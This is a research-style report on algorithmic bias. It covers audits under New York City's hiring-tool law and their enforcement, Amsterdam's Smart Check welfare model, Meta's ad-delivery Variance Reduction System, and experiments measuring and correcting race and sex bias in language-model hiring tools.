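The audit may also describe other employers' hiring. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on other firms' data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, for tools made by the vendor HireVue. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. If one employer's cutoff excludes many Black applicants, the pooled figure may hide it.

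When real data are scarce, auditors can use test data, for which the city sets no standards. About 16% of the reports used test data. One used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Audits like these provide no evidence of how the tool treats real people.

This law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so even a fully compliant audit can leave out disability, age, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, and what recruiters do with the applicants the tool passes on to them.

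### How many employers complied?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

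When no report can be found, as with 95% of these employers, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to obey it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply for jobs.

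The reports that did appear were mostly favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These results are less contradictory than they look, because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, so the nine low ones could have been in a single report or spread over nine. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by enough to put the ratio below 0.8, while the others showed no clear pattern. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

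Some evidence suggests that employers withhold the worst results. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors in these interviews said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

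An employer's lawyer could easily recommend not publishing the audit results. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published ratios as evidence could cost much more. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact enforcement may make employers less afraid to publish a bad ratio, but it also gives them less reason to fix it.

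Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. They blame industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt, and they found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. They also fault the law's assumption that informed applicants and worried companies would drive out biased tools. Applicants who need a job cannot easily refuse an employer's software. Wright and colleagues also did not find a report with figures explained well enough to help anyone decide.

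In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the same test on rival products and named the companies that built them, which could retrain their models. Local Law 144, by contrast, puts the duty to audit on employers, most of which lease their tools and can't retrain them. An employer can change its cutoff or its supplier, but audit reports based on different applicants and pooled data don't show which supplier would be better.

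### Who checks the employers?

The city department that enforces the law relied almost entirely on complaints. A complaint is supposed to include the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received few complaints and no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

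In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about these tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

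The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies posted the results. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

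Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.) The department promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely and check that employers repeat them each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

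The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* also describes a strategy of enforcing existing laws against technology companies. These are signs of what the department may do, but it is unclear whether it has imposed any fines under Local Law 144.

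### Has the law changed who gets hired?

No known study shows that the law has made a biased tool fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that, because of how the law is designed, researchers cannot tell whether discrimination has fallen, risen or become harder to see.

The published audits don't show whether auditing changes the systems. None date from before the law, and repeat audits are hard to compare. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some of the 2024 reports reused data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers a reader can't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. A better ratio might come from a corrected model, a different mix of employers in the pooled data, or more applicants leaving the race question blank.

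The clearest change in behaviour was at one employer that answered Wright and colleagues' letter. It had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That would have helped minority applicants only if the recruiters who took over were fairer than the software, and no law requires an employer to audit its recruiters' decisions in this way.

A convincing study would compare who applied and who was hired before and after July 2023, at employers the law affected and at similar ones outside the city. It would need applicant records, which employers hold and have little reason to share. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A study limited to employees would miss the applicants whom a screening tool rejects.

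## What happened when corrected systems went into use?

An organisation that finds a bias in its own system usually tests a fix on old cases, but the fix may work differently on new ones. Outsiders rarely see both sets of results. Two exceptions are a system that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications and one that Meta built to deliver adverts. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and results, and a court settlement required Meta to report regularly.

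### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first check. Officials wanted it to flag fewer people, find more of the applications with real errors, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

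Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could be a proxy for ethnicity. The model added up the contributions of its inputs, so staff could see what had raised someone's score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model, describes two weaknesses in these records in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so the model may have learned any prejudice in those judgements. The records also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers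 normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

### Choosing what to equalise

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Officials knew that a needless investigation can do harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

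| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who merited no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. The difference in false positive rates was 70%. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so the model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate.

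The city's measure hides part of the gap because it depends on how many people in each group merit investigation:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that merits no investigation

The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants were labelled "investigation-worthy". If the city had set the same false positive share, 15%, for both groups, the model would still have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not.

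The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured the errors of its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the training data

Smart Check didn't use nationality, so the city couldn't remove the bias by deleting that input. The city instead used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training.

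Suppose 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality and 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality are labelled investigation-worthy in the records. If nationality and the label were unrelated, 50 people in each group would have the label. The usual method gives each record a weight equal to the expected number of records with that nationality group and label, divided by the actual number.

| Type of record | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
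|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

In training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as one on a record with a weight of 0.83. With these weights, both groups seem equally likely to merit investigation, so inputs that act as proxies for nationality are less useful for prediction. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. One advantage of this method is that the finished model doesn't need an applicant's nationality as an input.

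In tests, the correction made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction might not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women. A council representing welfare recipients had already asked the city to stop. The council had persuaded officials to drop some inputs, including age, but argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

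### The 2023 pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot lasted from June to August 2023, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch algorithm register lists April to July.

The biases returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' process but was not noticeably better at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

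According to the register, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flag was justified, and a different employee made the final decision on the application, so a wrong flag did not necessarily mean that someone lost their welfare.

### Why did the bias reverse?

The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low. A model trained on records in which over half the people merit investigation will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. Raising the cutoff would have reduced wrong flags, but it would not obviously have changed which groups received more of them.

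The reweighting may also have pushed the model too far the other way, if the original gap between nationalities was smaller among new applicants than in the old records. This can't easily explain the change for women, because the city never corrected for gender. A change in who was applying could explain both reversals, if the new applicants differed from earlier ones in their assets, addresses or other inputs.

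Another possible cause is the way staff judged the flags. If staff were quicker to confirm suspicions about men and non-Dutch applicants, more of the flags on those groups would count as correct, and a larger share of the recorded errors would involve women and Dutch applicants. The caseworkers' own errors followed that pattern, but when experts checked the first model's flags, they found the opposite pattern.

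Chance may also have contributed to the 22% difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, that difference would mean 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 wrongly flagged men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12.

The available data can't settle the question. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. It could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the corrected model differed slightly from those in its bias report. The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed every application alongside the model during the pilot. If they didn't, nobody knows how many applications the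 model should have flagged but missed.

### Were the trade-offs inevitable?

Lighthouse Reports says that if groups differ in how often they merit investigation, narrowing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. The mathematical incompatibility results show only that an imperfect model can't close all these gaps completely, so they don't rule out narrowing all of them.

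Suppose that, in each group, a better model flagged 80% of the applications that merited investigation and 10% of those that did not. With the base rates implied by the first model's figures, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to zero. The gap in false discovery rates would fall from 6.3 points to 4.6, and the gap in selection rates from 18 points to 9.

The claim is closer to the truth when a developer can't make the model more accurate. For instance, raising the cutoff for non-Dutch applicants would have reduced their false positive rate, but it would probably also have made flags on them more reliable. Those flags were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates would have grown.

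Helping one group can hurt another, as happened with parents. Lighthouse Reports also calls this unavoidable, but no theorem requires it. The city's bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children, so the city could not have used it to detect the problem, let alone try to correct it.

### Back to the caseworkers

Amsterdam went back to a process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The same groups fared worse in the pilot, so ending it may not have made screening any fairer, though it did stop the increase in investigations. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has pointed out that returning to the old process also meant choosing a biased one. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

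The register now lists Smart Check as "out of use". Its entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive traits, and doesn't mention the pilot's results.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Smart Check's correction failed on new applicants, but Meta's worked in live use, at least by the measure the company had agreed to meet. An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, and Meta's algorithms determine which of those people do see it, partly by predicting who will click. An advert for flats that is open to everyone in a city can therefore reach mostly white users, even if the landlord never intended this.

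In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that both its targeting tools and its delivery algorithms broke the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to pay a penalty of $115,054, stop using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and build the Variance Reduction System. Meta began applying the system to housing adverts in January 2023 and later extended it voluntarily to adverts for jobs and credit.

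Its purpose is to make the people who see an advert resemble the people who could have seen it. For each advert, Meta calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

The delivered share is a group's share of the advert's impressions, or appearances on someone's screen. Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible shares.

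The eligible share depends on how many adverts of any kind people in the chosen audience saw over the past 30 days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women saw twice as many adverts, the eligible shares are one third for men and two thirds for women. An advert could then have zero variance while women received twice as many impressions as men.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. It calculates variance separately for sex and race.

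### Did Meta meet its targets?

The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts with variance at or below 10% and 5%. These targets rose in stages until the end of 2023, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The table gives the figures for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Achieved, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
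|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results for 2024 come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is the consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays as its independent reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. The firm recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied and tested the method on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, but considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

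Both parties presented the system as a success. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department said the system would substantially reduce the disparities and hoped other companies would follow Meta's lead. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta called the reviewer's first report another step towards fairness in its advertising. But meeting a target doesn't show how much difference the system made, because some adverts would have met it anyway.

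### How the system changes bids

Whenever Meta can show someone an advert, it runs an auction between the adverts aimed at that person. The one with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is how likely the person is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 10, an action rate of 5% and a quality score of 0.1, for a total value of 0.6. It loses to a rival with a value of 0.65. If the Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by 1.2, the housing advert's value rises to 0.7 and it wins.

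The system repeatedly measures an advert's variance while it runs. A trained model then uses the latest measurement and a summary of the potential viewer to raise or lower the bid. The model doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race directly. Meta normally sets bids on advertisers' behalf and doesn't report these adjustments, so an advertiser can't see how they affect the cost.

### The outside test

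Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same adverts with and without the system, which they turned on by labelling an advert as housing. Meta can reject real housing adverts that lack this label, so they used six non-housing adverts, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

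Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20. The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies in each pair went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. There were 36 pairs in total, with three repetitions for sex and three for race.

Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. The system reduced it to below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

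The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with the system on. This could make the system look more accurate than it is. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, is close to the 43% and 57% among matching Facebook accounts, which suggests it is roughly right.

With the system on, results improved, but adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six pairs using the hair advert, both of the groups compared saw less of it (levelling down). These were small, one-day campaigns, and the system took a few hours to start working, so these effects could be different in longer campaigns.

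The researchers also tested the voluntary extension to jobs and credit. With no label, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair advert were Black. This fell to 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing advert, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advert. The test used only one advert, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where the settlement didn't require one.

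### A cheaper correction

Imana and colleagues also split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared this with a single $20 campaign using Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group and cost less per person. Fairness therefore did not require the extra cost of Meta's system.

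With this method, an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people in their audience. The settlement also barred Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by race. Meta could split the budgets itself using the estimates it already has, but that would use race more directly than its current system does.

### What the targets missed

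The settlement counted impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each receive half of the impressions. If each group also makes up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though the advert has reached 100 times as many men as women.

The targets also gave every advert above the minimum size the same weight. Imana and colleagues illustrated the problem with 32,867 political adverts that had 1.3 billion impressions in total. If Meta had left out the largest 19% of these adverts, as the 10% target for race would have allowed, 79% of the impressions would have gone uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this.

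*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of this research for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the system does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of traits. An advert could therefore have no variance by race or sex and still reach very few Black women. Neither the reviewer's reports nor the outside test tracked whether people found a home, a job or a loan, so the known benefits concern only who saw the adverts.

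### Does the system still run?

Court oversight and Meta's duty to run the system were due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system is still running. The settlement required a report every four months, but the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists only five and was last updated in January 2025. The latest report is from October 2024, with an update that December.

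Meta still has some reason to keep the system. The Fair Housing Act remains in force, and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lasted only as long as the agreement. But the federal government's retreat from disparate impact makes such a lawsuit less likely, and dropping the system might let advertisers reach more people for the same money.

Outsiders could find out whether Meta still uses the system without asking Meta. The method used by Imana and colleagues needs only an ordinary advertiser's account, and their 36 pairs of adverts had a total budget of $1,440. If declaring an advert to be about housing no longer changed who saw it, Meta would probably have switched the system off.

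## How do hiring tools treat women and minority applicants, and what corrects them?

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The software learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down applicants who had attended an all-women college, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*.

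A model of this kind learns which words distinguish successful past applicants from unsuccessful ones. If a hypothetical company had hired 10% of all applicants but only 4% of those who mentioned a women's college, the model would score applicants lower for mentioning one. It can't determine from these hiring rates whether those women were weaker candidates or recruiters had turned down good ones.

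Amazon's engineers made the software ignore these terms, but other words could still indicate an applicant's sex. Reuters found that the software favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It is unclear whether any woman was turned down for a job because of the software. Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at its ratings but didn't rely on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

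### Changing only the name

Newer hiring tools often use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which learn from far more text than one company's hiring records. To test these tools for bias, researchers have adapted the audit studies that economists developed for human employers. The best-known audit study, published by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, found that applicants in Boston and Chicago with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

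To test a language model for bias, researchers give it the same CV under different names and compare its answers. Any consistent difference must come from the name. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, so researchers use many names for each group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Names give little indication of disability, sexual orientation or whether someone is transgender, so these experiments usually leave those groups out.

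### Which names do the models prefer?

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank each CV by how closely its numbers match the job's. They used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. White names had a statistically significant lead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names led in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. These percentages don't measure how much more likely one group was to get an interview.

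*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores than equally qualified white men. With a fixed hiring cutoff, these differences would change an applicant's chances by about one to three percentage points.

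*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of models. It had 14 models act as hiring managers and decide, yes or no, whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and up to 48,048 pairs who differed only by sex. The table shows six of the models.

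| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Sex gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
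| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names or men. Nine of the other 13 favoured Black names, although two of those gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of tests. The largest of the nine gaps was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rates for Black and white candidates differed by only 3 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The reported gap implies that it accepted only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the white candidate in about 1,460. Some of these differences may be reactions to a particular name rather than to race. Either way, many applicants of both races would have lost an interview because of their names.

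Comparing two names also doesn't show whether the model raised one candidate's score or lowered the other's, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a third version of each CV with no name. One model rated an underqualified CV lower when it had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. Another model rated a well-qualified CV higher with either name than without one. Hiding names could therefore change an applicant's chances even where there is no gap between groups.

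### Why do the results disagree?

The age of the models is probably part of the answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which teaches a model how to behave after it has learned from raw text, first pushed models past neutrality and has since moved some back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account: GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. But the study included only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained. Size may matter too, since a larger Llama model released a few months after Llama-3.1-8B had no clear racial gap.

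The models' age can't explain all of these differences. An and colleagues found higher scores for women in tests that included GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the same model favoured men. The model had to score a CV in the first experiment and answer yes or no in the second. Wilson and Caliskan's models only measured how well two texts matched, and developers may not have trained them to avoid discrimination as they do chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a model matching freelancers to projects gave very little weight to gender or ethnicity.

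The wording of a job advert can also change the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several experiments in which models favoured women, and one in which ChatGPT picked up the gendered language of adverts in male-dominated fields. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in a post from 1 to 10. When the advert used subtly exclusionary language, Black personas had the lowest scores, about 6.8 for both men and women. Inclusive wording largely removed the differences. This experiment measures how models simulate people's responses to an advert, so it is more relevant to tools that recommend jobs than to tools that screen applicants.

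When a model compares two CVs side by side, their order can affect its choice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and a preference for one position were about as large as the demographic effects. If a researcher always put the white candidate first, a preference for the first CV would look like a preference for white candidates. Researchers can avoid this by swapping the order and averaging the results, but an employer that runs each comparison once would not remove the effect of order.

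Most of this research uses American names. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* describes one study in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing names associated with caste, gender or region had no significant effect on how models judged interview transcripts.

### Instructions that stopped working

The easiest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate, which removed nearly all of the measured bias in early experiments. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the request was more like a real employer's.

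Researchers used real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names to signal race and sex. Every request to the models included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In the simple version of the task, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 points for the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

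With these details, the gaps returned. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta, three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Every clear gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

Praise for diversity on Meta's careers page doesn't seem to explain the gaps, which remained about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase of that kind. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore undo a correction that had passed every earlier test by adding one ordinary sentence to the instructions.

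Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex, and none of its written explanations mentioned either. Deleting names would not have been enough to remove the bias, because the models also favoured otherwise anonymous candidates in an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

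### Changing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using this information at all. As a language model reads a CV, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black and white people and took the difference between the two averages. This difference gives a direction, and a text's position along it indicates, roughly, which race the model associates with the person. The edit moves every text to the midpoint between the two groups:

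new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

If texts about white people average +3 along this direction and texts about Black people average −1, the midpoint is +1. The edit sets every applicant's position to +1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer of the model and for every piece of the text.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, even though the researchers found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

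The edit lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice exam by less than half a percentage point for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't apply it without the developer's help.

The gaps in these tests favoured Black candidates and women, so removing the gaps would mainly help white candidates and men. If the number of interviews is fixed, some Black and female applicants who would have received one would miss out. The same edit should have the opposite effect on a tool that favoured white men, though Karvonen and Marks found no such case to test. Debiasing a hiring tool therefore may not increase the number of women or minority applicants who get interviews.

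The tests covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. They also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening tool would normally have.

### Taking a chance on unfamiliar candidates

The Amazon model's problem was that it learned from people the company had already hired. Li, Raymond and Bergman, in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), address this by having the algorithm look for candidates it knows little about. An ordinary model ranks candidates by their estimated chance of success. Theirs adds a bonus for uncertainty:

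score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

For instance, one applicant might resemble hundreds of people the firm has interviewed and have an estimated 12% chance of an offer, plus a bonus of 1 point. Another might come from a background the firm has rarely considered and have an estimated 10% chance, plus a bonus of 4 points. The second applicant ranks higher, by 14 to 13. If the firm interviews more people from that background and they do badly, the bonus shrinks and the estimate falls. If they do well, the firm has found good candidates whom the ordinary model would have missed.

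Li and colleagues tested this on applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Compared with the company's recruiters, the exploring algorithm chose candidates who were more likely to be worth hiring, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. An ordinary algorithm trained on past results also chose more hireable candidates, but far fewer Black and Hispanic ones. This suggests that, at least at this company, a tool could be accurate without excluding minority applicants.

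The experiment used past applications, so nobody got or lost an interview because of it. The researchers had to estimate how candidates the company never interviewed would have done. They measured success by whether a candidate received an offer, so any bias among the company's interviewers would affect the results.

### Trials with real applicants and recruiters

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023) report two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry. In the first, they told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a person would. Telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates for the application. Survey responses suggested that women were more willing to apply because they expected less bias from AI.

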